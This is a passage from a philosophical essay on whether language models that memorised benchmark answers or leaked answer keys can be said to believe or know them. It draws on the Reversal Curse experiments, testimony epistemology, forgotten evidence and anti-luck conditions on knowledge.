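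Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that has worked before, and A accepts the answer. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't help. They argue that A had been supplying the meaning of the octopus's replies.

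Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat models give much more sensible advice, but this doesn't refute the argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Their developers have also trained them on human ratings of their answers, and often on images. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment might also give better advice if it had overheard enough conversations about bears, without understanding any of them.

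The argument looks weaker for arithmetic. Bender and Koller allow that intents can concern abstract things, and prime numbers are abstract. Most of what people know about primes is how they relate to division, multiplication and other numbers, and text is full of those relations. Piantadosi and Hill, in a reply that Lederman and Mahowald summarize, hold that meaning consists in such relations among concepts. The octopus may therefore be about as well placed as anyone to learn about primes, even if it is badly placed to learn about coconuts. This doesn't help with the test question about the red-tailed hawk and the gecko, which are physical things.

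In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) question the assumption that a speaker needs contact with a thing to talk about it. Suppose ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Yet all Luke has read about Peano is one false sentence, so his only substantive belief about Peano actually describes Gödel.

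According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano, whatever Luke believes, because he got it from a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man. This view is called *externalism*, and Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1970s. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, also applies it to AI. The book's example is the sentence "John is in Paris". However closely you examined the speaker, you wouldn't find out what "Paris" is about. In one of Putnam's examples, a person who can't tell elms from beeches can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

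A model's training text comes from the same community. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the question is whether the model belongs to that community or is more like the ants, and they don't claim to have settled it. They consider the objection that using a word requires intending to use it as others do, and reply that this can't mean consciously thinking about one's community, since children use words without doing so. They leave open whether a model can have a less demanding kind of intention.

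If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the "10" in a model's output refers to the number ten, and "primes" and "between 100 and 150" refer to what they usually do. This still isn't belief. Mandelkern and Linzen ask about a model's words and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, even though the photocopier has no beliefs.

### Libraries and librarians

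Lederman and Mahowald use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, that pass on what people have written and have no beliefs of their own. They trace this view to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence has *basic* meaning because the biographer has beliefs and intentions. A photocopy of the sentence has *derivative* meaning, which it inherits through its causal link to the original, even if someone made the copy by accident.

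Models also produce sentences nobody has written before, which poses an obvious difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can have derivative meaning too. A program that picks words from a text at random won't produce a meaningful sentence, even if it happens to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564". But modern models reliably produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. They argue that this dependence on the training text is enough for the inherited meanings of the words to combine into a meaningful sentence, whether or not the sentence is true.

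The harder case for bibliotechnism is *novel reference*. Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them, and give facts about them under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the reference can't come from the training text.

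Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the meaning might come from people elsewhere in the process. Human ratings during training could supply it, but they expect that models without such training could do the task too. The developers' intentions could supply it, but two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's copy produced meaningful text. The user might intend the name to refer to whomever the facts fit, but a randomly generated prompt could make the same request without a user.

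Lederman and Mahowald find Cappelen and Dever's idea that meaning can come from the reader the most promising. But it has trouble explaining why wind-blown marks in the sand, which a reader would understand equally well, mean nothing. The simplest explanation of how "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre may be that the model intends it to. On interpretationism, that is evidence that the model has intentions, and with them beliefs. They present this as some evidence for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be right, and they assume that models can do such tasks reliably.

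A model that recites a memorized benchmark answer, by contrast, is like a photocopier, because it reproduces words from its training text. Whatever "Marion Starlight" shows about models in general, a recited "10" adds no further evidence for it. A librarian has beliefs but can still read a page aloud without believing it. Similarly, someone could accept every step of Lederman and Mahowald's argument, conclude that a model has many beliefs, and still deny that it believes the memorized answer.

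The photocopier analogy does suggest what a recited answer might mean. If the person who typed the key meant that there are ten primes between 100 and 150, the model's "10" repeats that claim. If they mistyped it as 11, the model repeats their false claim. In both cases the claim is theirs, and whether the model also accepts it is a separate question.

### Facts that work in one direction

The number 10 is the answer to many questions, so nobody could be expected to get from "10" back to Question 17. But many facts pair two things that each identify the other, and someone who believes such a fact should be able to get from either one to the other. In 2023 researchers found that language models often could not do this.

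Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned models on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for one group of 30 people, and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the models that a fact can be stated either way. The test prompts used wordings that had not appeared in training.

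| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) trained on | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent figure is low partly because matching a whole description word for word is harder than matching a name. In the runs with the name first, models prompted with the description gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings did not help.

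A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a given celebrity 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for each parent's child, it succeeded 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals.

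In a third experiment, on Llama models, instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer" led to more than 80 percent accuracy on the questions. When the instructions put the answer first, as in "give this answer when you see this question", accuracy stayed below 7 percent, which the researchers attributed to chance. A leaked question-and-answer pair puts the question first, as the test does. If these results carry over, a textbook sentence that puts the answer first, such as "Ten primes lie between 100 and 150", may do little to help a model answer the question later.

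There is a simple argument that a model that can't reverse a fact doesn't believe it. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. Anyone who understands and believes one of these statements also believes the other, so a model with no trace of the second belief can't have had the first.

A person can believe something and fail to retrieve it, so a model's failure to reverse a fact doesn't show that it lacks the belief. Most people need to run through part of the alphabet to say which letter comes before Q. Someone who knows that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer might well fail to think of him on hearing her name alone. Berglund and colleagues point out that people also find backward recall harder, though they know of no effect in people as stark as the one in the models. The models could work out "B is A" when given "A is B"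 in the prompt, so they were not missing the logic.

A person who doesn't recognize the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" will usually remember her when asked, "Tom Cruise's mother?" The comparable test for a model would supply both the name and the description. The model could then go from name to description, the direction it learned, and might well confirm the match. If it can't produce the name from the description alone, that mainly shows it can't retrieve the fact from the description. On a dispositional account, a model that reliably describes Daphne Barrington, in wordings it has never seen, has some of a believer's dispositions and lacks others. That is more than storing a string, and it may be best to call it a borderline case of belief.

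*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces the failure partly to the training objective. When A comes before B in the training text, a model learning to predict the next word practices predicting B from A but not A from B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models on each text twice, forward and reversed, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. These models did much better on reversal tasks than models with standard training. They argue that without reverse training, the problem remains even with trillions of tokens of training text, because so many facts are rare.

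Passing a reversal test also proves little. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. The first used BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. The second used Gemma 3, which reads left to right, and gave it a copy of each sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence. On the invented celebrities, ordinary training left reversal accuracy near zero, while BERT reached 86 percent and Gemma 45 percent. Accuracy fell to zero for both when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, so the models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict that name.

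They then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. If a model stored a single fact usable in both directions, the two patterns should be similar. They were far apart, and the researchers found no consistent shift from one to the other. In Gemma, a simple classifier given the difference between two patterns could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. These results are consistent with the models storing each direction separately. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so it might have missed a more complicated link, and both models are small by current standards.

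To a representationalist, two unconnected entries look more like two memorized answers that happen to agree than like one belief. A dispositionalist has no reason to object to the separate entries, as long as the model behaves properly in both directions. Nobody would stop crediting a person with a belief after learning that their brain had stored it twice.

### Knowing without believing

So far we have assumed that knowledge requires belief. Definitions of knowledge as true belief, which Fierro and colleagues put to their respondents, include this requirement, as do most stricter definitions. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described an apparent counterexample.

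In Radford's example, Jean, a French Canadian, is sure he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, he hesitates and feels he is guessing, yet he gets several answers right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. When he learns this, he concludes that he must have picked up some English history. Radford held that Jean knew the date all along without believing it. Other philosophers, such as David Armstrong, replied that the case was too unclear to count against a theory of knowledge. Radford answered that perhaps it was clear, and the debate went little further.

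In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010; journal version 2013) asked non-philosophers about their own version of the case. Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death to a friend only hours before. The last question asks for that date. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics. She can't recall the date, decides she will have to guess, and writes "1603".

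They asked passersby on a university campus to read the story and answer one question. Of the 30 people asked whether Kate *knew* the date, 87 percent said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she *believed* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 37 percent said yes. Across five stories of this kind, 77 percent attributed knowledge and 41 percent belief. In another of the stories, a woman who has just watched a horror film about creatures hatching in faucets screams when her friend turns on the tap. Most people said she knew that only water would come out, and few said she believed it.

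The participants were small groups of students and passersby, and their responses don't show that someone can know something without believing it. People may hear "believe" as a question about what was going through Kate's mind, and so deny only that she had an occurrent belief. She had a dispositional belief that morning, and a minute of panic surely didn't erase it. When "think" replaced "believe" in the question, 77 percent said yes for Kate, although some of them may have taken "think" to mean "suspect". Asked whether someone can, in general, know a thing without believing it, 21 of 40 people said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel claim only that the standard view, that knowledge requires belief, isn't obvious and needs an argument.

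If they are right, a model might know an answer that it doesn't believe. One possible explanation for people's responses is that knowledge requires only the capacity to get something right, while belief requires a broader tendency to think and act accordingly. A model that reliably gives "10" has at least some kind of capacity.

But Jean and Kate are quite different from a model with a contaminated training set. Both had learned the date in an ordinary way, and Kate certainly believed it before the panic. Her "1603" is what remains of a belief she formed by studying, which may be why people are so willing to say she knew. A model may never have had the belief. Kate also would not have written whatever number was on a leaked key, whereas the key-learner writes 11 if the key has 11. Someone who drops the belief condition still has to explain why Kate's capacity amounts to knowledge and whether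 the key-learner's does too.

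## Is an answer learned from a leaked key like a fact learned from a teacher?

It is still unclear whether a model believes the answers it recites. Assuming for now that it does, its position resembles that of a student who believes there are ten primes between 100 and 150 because a teacher said so, and has never counted them. Hardly anyone would deny that the student knows this. If the comparison holds, a model that learned the same answer from a leaked key knows it too.

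### The case for treating a key as testimony

Most of what anyone knows is second-hand. People know their date of birth and the distance to the Moon because someone told them or wrote it down, and nobody expects them to have measured the distance. So a model's inability to derive an answer doesn't by itself set it apart from an ordinary educated person.

A correct answer key also looks like a good source. An examiner counted the primes, perhaps a colleague checked the count, and one of them wrote "10" beside Question 17. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an *inheritance view*, on which a hearer's belief rests on whatever evidence the speaker has. In an example from the philosopher David Owens, you prove a theorem and tell me it is true, and my belief then rests on your proof, although I have never seen it. By the same reasoning, a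 belief learned from the key would rest on the examiner's count.

The inheritance view has a problem when speakers' evidence conflicts. Two detectives each tell you that exactly one person stole the curry. One has excellent evidence that it was Steph alone, and the other has excellent evidence that it was Seth alone. You seem justified in believing that there was one thief, yet the evidence you would inherit points to two different people. This is a reason to look for another account of how testimony justifies belief, but not to doubt that you learned something from the detectives.

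One might object that a leaked key is not testimony to candidates, because the examiner did not write it for them. C. A. J. Coady's influential definition counts a statement as testimony only if the speaker directs it to people who need evidence on the matter, which includes the markers but not someone who learns from the leaked key. Jennifer Lackey's broader definition separates what a speaker intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey, and a stolen key can be testimony in the second sense. Coady's restriction also seems to matter little for knowledge, since a burglar who reads a confidential medical file knows the diagnosis even though he was wrong to read it.

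Some facts can be learned only by being told. Nobody could work out the registry values in Singh's LeakScale experiment, just as nobody could work out a stranger's phone number.

### What the hearer has to bring

Because people also hear many false things, philosophers have asked what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker.

*Reductionists*, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, set two conditions. The hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not rest ultimately on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered evidence that the testimony is false or probably false. The view gets its name from the claim that trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you hear him say it, remember that such reports have usually been right, and infer that he has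 a puppy.

Reductionists disagree about how general the reasons must be. *Global* reductionists want reasons to think that testimony as a whole is reliable. Critics reply that nobody could collect these, because to check Alice you would ask Bill, to check Bill you would ask Carly, and eventually you would be back to Alice. *Local* reductionists want reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. You can get these for a friend by visiting him a few times and seeing the puppies he told you about. But a visitor to a foreign city seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to the hotel with almost no evidence about the stranger. Three-year-olds also learn from their parents, though they haven't lived long enough to check many of their parents' reports.

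*Non-reductionists*, who look back to Thomas Reid, drop the demand for positive reasons. They hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is an undefeated defeater. This view easily accounts for the child and the visitor, but critics think it licenses gullibility. In one of Lackey's examples, you see aliens from another planet drop a notebook that describes, in what looks like English, how hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence for or against this, and believing it seems irrational. Some non-reductionists therefore add that a hearer must watch for defeaters as well as lack them.

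Some views are hybrids. Elizabeth Fricker has proposed that adults need positive reasons to trust a speaker but young children don't. Lackey requires that the speaker be reliable and that the hearer have reasons, though only ones good enough to make trust not irrational.

A student who is told a fact by a teacher meets all of these conditions. A twelve-year-old has seen teachers be right about many things, including things the child could check, and would probably notice if this teacher seemed drunk or was obviously joking.

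### What training supplies

A model trained only on text has difficulty meeting the reductionist's first condition, because nearly all its evidence comes from what people wrote. It cannot check a claim about a puppy by going to see the puppy. Arithmetic and programming are partial exceptions. A model that can count primes could check the key, and during reinforcement learning a program can run the model's code and reward code that works.

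Training can, however, produce something like a record of which sources have been right. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a meaningless alias. Other training items defined the aliases. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data, and those with another tag always disagreed. The second stage used only new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions that could show which were right.

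In later tests, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from its earlier training. The effect was small and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. The model also took in definitions from the unreliable source to some extent, even in the first stage, where using them made its answers worse. But when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on both stages' data together.

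This probably isn't the positive reason a local reductionist requires, because the reliable tag gained its advantage by agreeing with other training text. If the question-and-answer pairs had been wrong, the tag that matched them would have gained the same advantage, as in the case of Alice, Bill and Carly. It's also doubtful that a changed tendency to learn from a tag amounts to *having* a reason, which on most accounts is something a believer can draw on when asked.

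Non-reductionism looks more promising for the model, because when the model trains on "Question 17: 10", it usually has no information against the entry. However, it would have absorbed the entry in much the same way even if it had such information, and Lackey describes a similar case. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin tells him, truthfully and on excellent evidence, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes him, but would have done so even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey holds that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving, although Kevin knows it and has told him.

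A model resembles Quinn because its training loss depends only on the text. The resemblance isn't complete, though. The source-tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows that what a model has already learned can affect how much it takes from a new sentence. That effect would have to be much stronger to make a model a careful listener.

### Whether the source has to know

Testimony also depends on the speaker. Much of the older literature assumed that testimony passes knowledge along, so you can't learn from me what I don't know. On that assumption, a leaked key looks like a poor source of knowledge, since a computer file knows nothing and the person who typed it may never have thought about primes.

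Lackey's best-known case is meant to refute the assumption. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade, believes as part of her faith that evolutionary theory is false. She recognizes that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. The pupils seem to know this, but Stella doesn't believe it, so if knowledge requires belief, she doesn't know it.

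Paul Faulkner accepts the case but replies that someone earlier in the chain, such as a scientist whose work the books report, did know. On his view, the pupils get their knowledge *through* Stella and *from* the scientist. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, try to block this reply with another case. A physicist observes a particle whose existence conflicts with his religion. He reports the observation in a paper to *Nature*, and two referees who share his religious belief repeat the experiment and get the same result. All three still believe the particle doesn't exist. Stella, now teaching physics, reads the article and teaches the result, which she doesn't believe either. Nobody in the chain believes that the particle exists, yet the students seem to learn that it does.

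Someone who thinks knowledge doesn't require belief could say that the physicists know about the particle but refuse to accept it. That would save the idea that testimony passes knowledge along, but weaken the requirement that a model believe its answers.

If Lackey is right, a source must make reliable statements but need not have reliable beliefs, as Zimmerman (2008) explains in a review of her book *Learning from Words*. A typist who accurately copies the examiner's notes can therefore be a good source about primes without having any view on them. A committee can also be a good source. In 2002 a United Nations commission published a report on population trends that combined its members' separate research, and before publication no single member had the evidence for all of it. Large benchmarks divide the labor in a similar way, and no one person has checked every gold label.

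Most copies of a benchmark on the web are further removed from anyone who checked the answers. Carter and Nickel describe Rupert, who has laryngitis and gets his eight-year-old son Ian to phone the internet provider. Ian repeats the technician's instructions without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the router. Rupert learns how to fix it because the technician is competent and Ian repeats the words accurately. A defender of the older view can still call this hearsay rather than testimony, since Ian endorses nothing. Someone who reposts a benchmark file is in Ian's position.

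The quality of the chain matters even when the hearer can't detect it. In a pair of cases from Sanford Goldberg, Wilma hears from Fred, whom she has good reason to trust, that Barney was at a conference all day. In one case Fred knows this. In the other he has uncharacteristically made it up, and it happens to be true. Wilma's reasoning is the same in both cases, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first. Suppose similarly that two models each train on an answer key that gives 10 for Question 17, but one key's author counted and the other's guessed. The models may be identical, yet at most one of them knows the answer, so inspecting a model could never settle by itself whether it knows.

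Robert Audi has raised a worry about Stella that applies more strongly to web text. She will presumably teach whatever the school requires, so pupils who rely on her word alone would have believed a false syllabus just as readily. Audi argues that these pupils don't know what she teaches them. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, they do know it, but not by testimony alone. Whether Stella's pupils know then depends on how easily the school might have required something false. For a model, the corresponding question is how easily its training text might have contained a false answer to Question 17. A carefully checked key is unlikely to contain one, but the same isn't true of everything else on the web.

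### Forgotten evidence

A model that recites "10" usually can't identify the document it got the answer from. A student who was told the answer can at first say "my teacher told me", but will probably forget the source and still know the answer. Most adults know that Vienna is the capital of Austria but have no idea who told them.

In epistemology, the problem of forgotten evidence is how a belief can stay justified after the believer forgets the grounds for it. It is awkward for anyone who thinks a belief is justified only by evidence the believer can now produce, because on that view people would lose most of their knowledge of geography within a few years of leaving school. One reply is that they still have some evidence, because the fact comes readily to mind and such memories have usually proved right. A more common view is that memory preserves justification, so a belief you formed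 on good grounds stays justified after you forget them.

The second reply has a consequence for bad beginnings. Suppose that Anna and Ben both believe that there are ten primes between 100 and 150. Anna got it from her teacher, and Ben got it from a boy who makes up numbers to impress people, as Ben well knew at the time. Twenty years later neither remembers the source. If memory preserves justification, Anna's belief is still a good one and Ben's is still a bad one, although they would say exactly the same things in its defense. Defenders of the view that testimony only passes knowledge along have used the same analogy, holding that you can no more get knowledge from a speaker who lacks it than remember today what you didn't know before. (Lackey disputes the claim about memory too.)

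So a model's failure to name its source doesn't count against it. If preservation is the right account, whether an answer counts as knowledge depends on how the model learned it. When Anna learned her answer, she took her teacher's word for it and knew whose word it was, but a model in training may not do the same.

### Four differences between training and being told

Anyone who answers yes has to account for four differences between the two cases. Some of these also apply to people who plainly learn from others, such as small children, and to rote pupils, who memorize a lesson without understanding it. The table gives a rough comparison.

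| Difference from the told student | Contaminated model | Small child | Rote pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| No act of acceptance | Holds | Often holds | Holds |
| No sense of who is speaking | Holds for most leaked text | Holds only in part | Does not hold |
| No filter for unreliable speakers | Mostly holds | Holds in part, but adults filter | Holds in part, but the school filters |
| Takes in words as strings | Holds for some items | Rarely holds | Holds |

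A student who learns a fact from a teacher hears the claim, understands it and accepts it as true. A model never considers during training whether to agree with an answer. If believing something on someone's word requires a decision, training doesn't include one, but neither does much human learning. A three-year-old who learns that the animal in the picture is a zebra hasn't considered whether to believe it, and adults pick up a great deal from conversation without noticing.

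The article *Testimonial knowledge* has a weaker requirement that is harder to dismiss: testimony must be the basis of a belief and not merely its cause. If a man croaks "I have lost my voice" and you believe him because of the croaking, his speaking caused your belief, but what he said was not its basis. You would have believed it just as firmly if he had croaked a nursery rhyme. For a model, the question is whether the content of the key is the basis of the answer. If the model has stored a string that it can only repeat, the text caused the output, but there is little sense in which its content is the basis. If the answer survives rewording and the model uses it in inferences, there is a better case that the content is the basis.

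On the *assurance view* of testimony, a speaker who tells you something gives you a guarantee, and that guarantee is what justifies your belief. Nobody has guaranteed anything to a model in training, or to someone who learns from a leaked key. But Lackey imagines an eavesdropper who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. The eavesdropper is as good a judge of your friend as you are, and it's hard to see how your belief could be better than hers just because your friend was talking to you. The assurance view also requires hearers to grasp what the speaker intends them to believe and why, which children generally can't do until they are five or six. If younger children learn from their parents, hearers can learn without grasping a guarantee.

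They may still need some idea of the source, and even a small child can tell its mother from a stranger. Models can respond to sources named in the text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting records about invented people, places and products, such as two different dates of birth for the same person. They attributed each record to an invented source and measured how this shifted the probabilities of the two answers. Eleven of the models favored government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users.

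This preference could flip toward a less credible source when its claim appeared more than once. Most models also usually chose an answer, although nothing in the records settled the question and they could have replied that it had no answer on the evidence given. These results concern text in a prompt, and training may work differently. But repetition also makes a model memorize, so the finding is not reassuring. A leaked key also often appears without its source. For example, a question-and-answer pair copied into a forum post may have nothing around it to show that it came from an examiner.

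Of the differences between a teacher and a leaked key, reductionists and cautious non-reductionists care most about filtering. A model that trained on both GSM8K's official answers and the dataset of deliberate mistakes had no teacher to tell it which was which. The experiment with source tags suggests that models do some filtering themselves, but imperfectly.

Some psychological evidence suggests that adults are poor at telling when a particular statement is false, and critics of reductionism use this to argue that reductionism would leave us with far less knowledge than we think we have. Small children are even less able to tell, and are protected mostly by parents and schools, which keep out many of the worst sources. Some philosophers, including Duncan Pritchard, hold that whether a hearer gains knowledge depends partly on the reliability of the other speakers in the same environment.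 Developers also filter training text, but they do it with programs, on a vast scale, and for many purposes besides truth, such as removing duplicates and spam, so even a filtered web crawl is very different from what a child hears at school.

Someone who has memorized only a line from a leaked answer key, or a model that has memorized only "C", has been told nothing about the subject of the question. A pupil who chants "seven eights are fifty-six" by rote is a middle case. The words express a fact about multiplication, and the pupil may be able to correctly answer "What is seven times eight?" without being able to lay out seven rows of eight counters. Teachers disagree about how much such a pupil knows, but few would say the chant alone shows the pupil has learned the fact.

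Unlike a rote pupil, a small child who learns from its father that the stove is hot understands the words and stays away from the stove. So the four differences don't have equal force. If lacking deliberate acceptance or a guarantee disqualified a model, it would also disqualify young children, whom most philosophers want to count as knowers. Storing mere strings would disqualify rote pupils too, which many people would accept. The weak filter is the hardest difference to excuse by pointing to children, because they are protected from falsehoods in other ways.

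### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, approaches the comparison by asking how errors get corrected. He starts from the claim that a representation can be about something in the world even if nothing in the world can now correct it.

He distinguishes two ways facts can constrain an output. With *derivative answerability*, people corrected the source material against the facts in the past, and the effects of those corrections survived training. With *live answerability*, a newly discovered error can affect what the system produces now. Suppose the first draft of an answer key had 11 for Question 17, but a checker recounted and the examiners changed it to 10 before a model trained on it. The model's "10" reflects that recount. If the key still had 11 when the model trained on it, and the examiners published a correction a month later,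 the model by itself would have no way to receive the correction.

Derivative answerability requires more than an origin in human text. Reynolds points out that dense propaganda can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of a body of careful measurements, although the propaganda was shaped by its audience and not by the facts. People wrote both GSM8K's official key and the dataset of deliberate mistakes, and a model can memorize either, but only the official answers were shaped by an attempt to get the arithmetic right.

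Reynolds reserves *corrective control* for cases in which live routes can detect an error and repair it. The unit he assesses is the whole arrangement, meaning the model together with any search tools, sensors, programs or human reviewers in use, and he lists five features that it needs. Applied to the misprinted key, they require that

- the correction, or the fact itself, can reach the arrangement,
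- the arrangement can register a conflict with the stored answer,
- the check does not merely repeat the original error, as asking the same model again probably would,
- the conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing, and
- the arrangement can change its answer for the better in time.

A model with web search might have all five for this question. A user can also change the answer by pasting the correction into a conversation, but the next conversation starts with the old answer unless some external memory stores the correction. Training against a checking program does correct the model, but only until training ends. A student taught by a teacher, by contrast, can hear on Friday that Monday's figure was wrong and remember the correction for good.

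Reynolds concludes from this that a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Ordinarily a speaker takes responsibility for a claim, and a hearer trusts the speaker under shared norms and stays open to reasons for doubt. The model has learned from what such exchanges produced without taking part in them. He therefore expects training to preserve the general patterns of a practice better than its particulars, such as exact quotations, the identity of sources and later reasons for doubt. He allows that particular strings can survive, as they did in memorized benchmarks, where enough repetition preserved even the misspelling "examble". But the origin of the key and any later corrections to it are the kind of particulars he expects to be lost.

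The best reply is that knowing a fact requires none of this. Evelyn has no standing in the conversation she overhears, yet she knows that the shop is open. Knowledge also doesn't seem to require that the knower can still be corrected. Suppose a sailor learned at school that there are ten primes between 100 and 150. He is now alone on an island with no books or radio, and he has forgotten how to check. No one can correct him, but he still knows the number. The example is especially clear because the answer will never change, so he needs a correction only if his teacher was wrong.

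Reynolds can accept much of this. He grants that even a system limited to text can support "genuine epistemic achievements", and he doesn't claim that models know nothing. His distinction matters more for a question such as who holds an office, because the answer can change after training and the model will go on giving the old one.

Someone could instead raise the standard for knowledge. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that models reliably pass on information that other people have justified, but lack *reflective* justification, and that only this produces knowledge. Reflective justification requires understanding why a claim is true or, failing that, consistently assessing the reliability of one's sources. A student who learns a fact from a teacher can assess the teacher's reliability. On Hila's account, a model reciting a leaked key does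 neither. Three-year-olds don't meet this standard, so anyone who uses it to deny that the model knows the answer must also say that small children know very little.

The reply is therefore strong against the demand for standing but weaker against the worry about filters. The sailor learned from a teacher backed by a school. A model whose only source on Question 17 was a carefully checked key is about as well placed as a trusting child in a good school, provided it learned the content and not just the string. If its training text also included the misprinted version, it is more like a child whose teachers contradict one another and who repeats whichever answer they heard most often.

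## Is a correct answer from memory knowledge or luck?

Suppose a model's training text included a carefully made answer key, with Question 17 written out in full and "10" beside it, and the model now believes there are ten primes between 100 and 150. This true belief is enough for knowledge in the weak sense. In the stronger sense, a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. Philosophers have proposed several conditions to rule out luck. The model easily meets some of them, but meets others only if they are read generously. The key-learner, who read the question in the exam and concluded from the key that there are ten, is in a similar position.

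### No false premises

Smith inferred his true belief about the ten coins from a false one, that Jones would get the job. An obvious repair is to add a fourth condition to justified true belief, that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false.

The key-learner can meet this condition by reasoning that the key has 10 for Question 17 and is nearly always right, so there are ten primes. Both premises are true. But a less careful key-learner might assume that the key is always right, when it has a misprint at Question 40. Their belief about primes would then rest on a falsehood, and most epistemologists deny that such a belief can be knowledge.

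Peter Klein is an exception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes his case of a man who believes he has an appointment on Monday because he remembers his secretary telling him so on Friday. The secretary actually told him on Thursday. Klein thinks the man still knows about the appointment, because his false belief entails a true one, that the secretary told him, and the true one is enough to support the conclusion. By the same reasoning, the careless key-learner knows the answer to Question 17, because the belief that the key is always right entails that it is right about that question, which is enough to support the answer.

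The model meets the condition trivially, since nothing suggests that it inferred the answer from any premises. But a person can meet the condition and still be right by luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James sees a robot dog that looks exactly like a real one and believes there is a dog in the field. His belief is true, because a real dog is hidden a few feet away. He didn't infer it from a falsehood, since he simply trusted his eyes, yet he doesn't know there is a dog in the field.

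An answer key can put a candidate in James's position. Suppose the examiner miscounted the primes and wrote 9, and the typist misread the handwriting as 10. The printed key is right because the two mistakes cancel out. A model trained on this *double-error key* has a true belief and has used no false premise, but the belief is true by luck. Any good account of knowledge should treat this key differently from the careful one.

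### Reliability and the generality problem

According to *process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to be able to defend the belief or remember its source, so a model could in principle have justified beliefs without any insight into its own workings.

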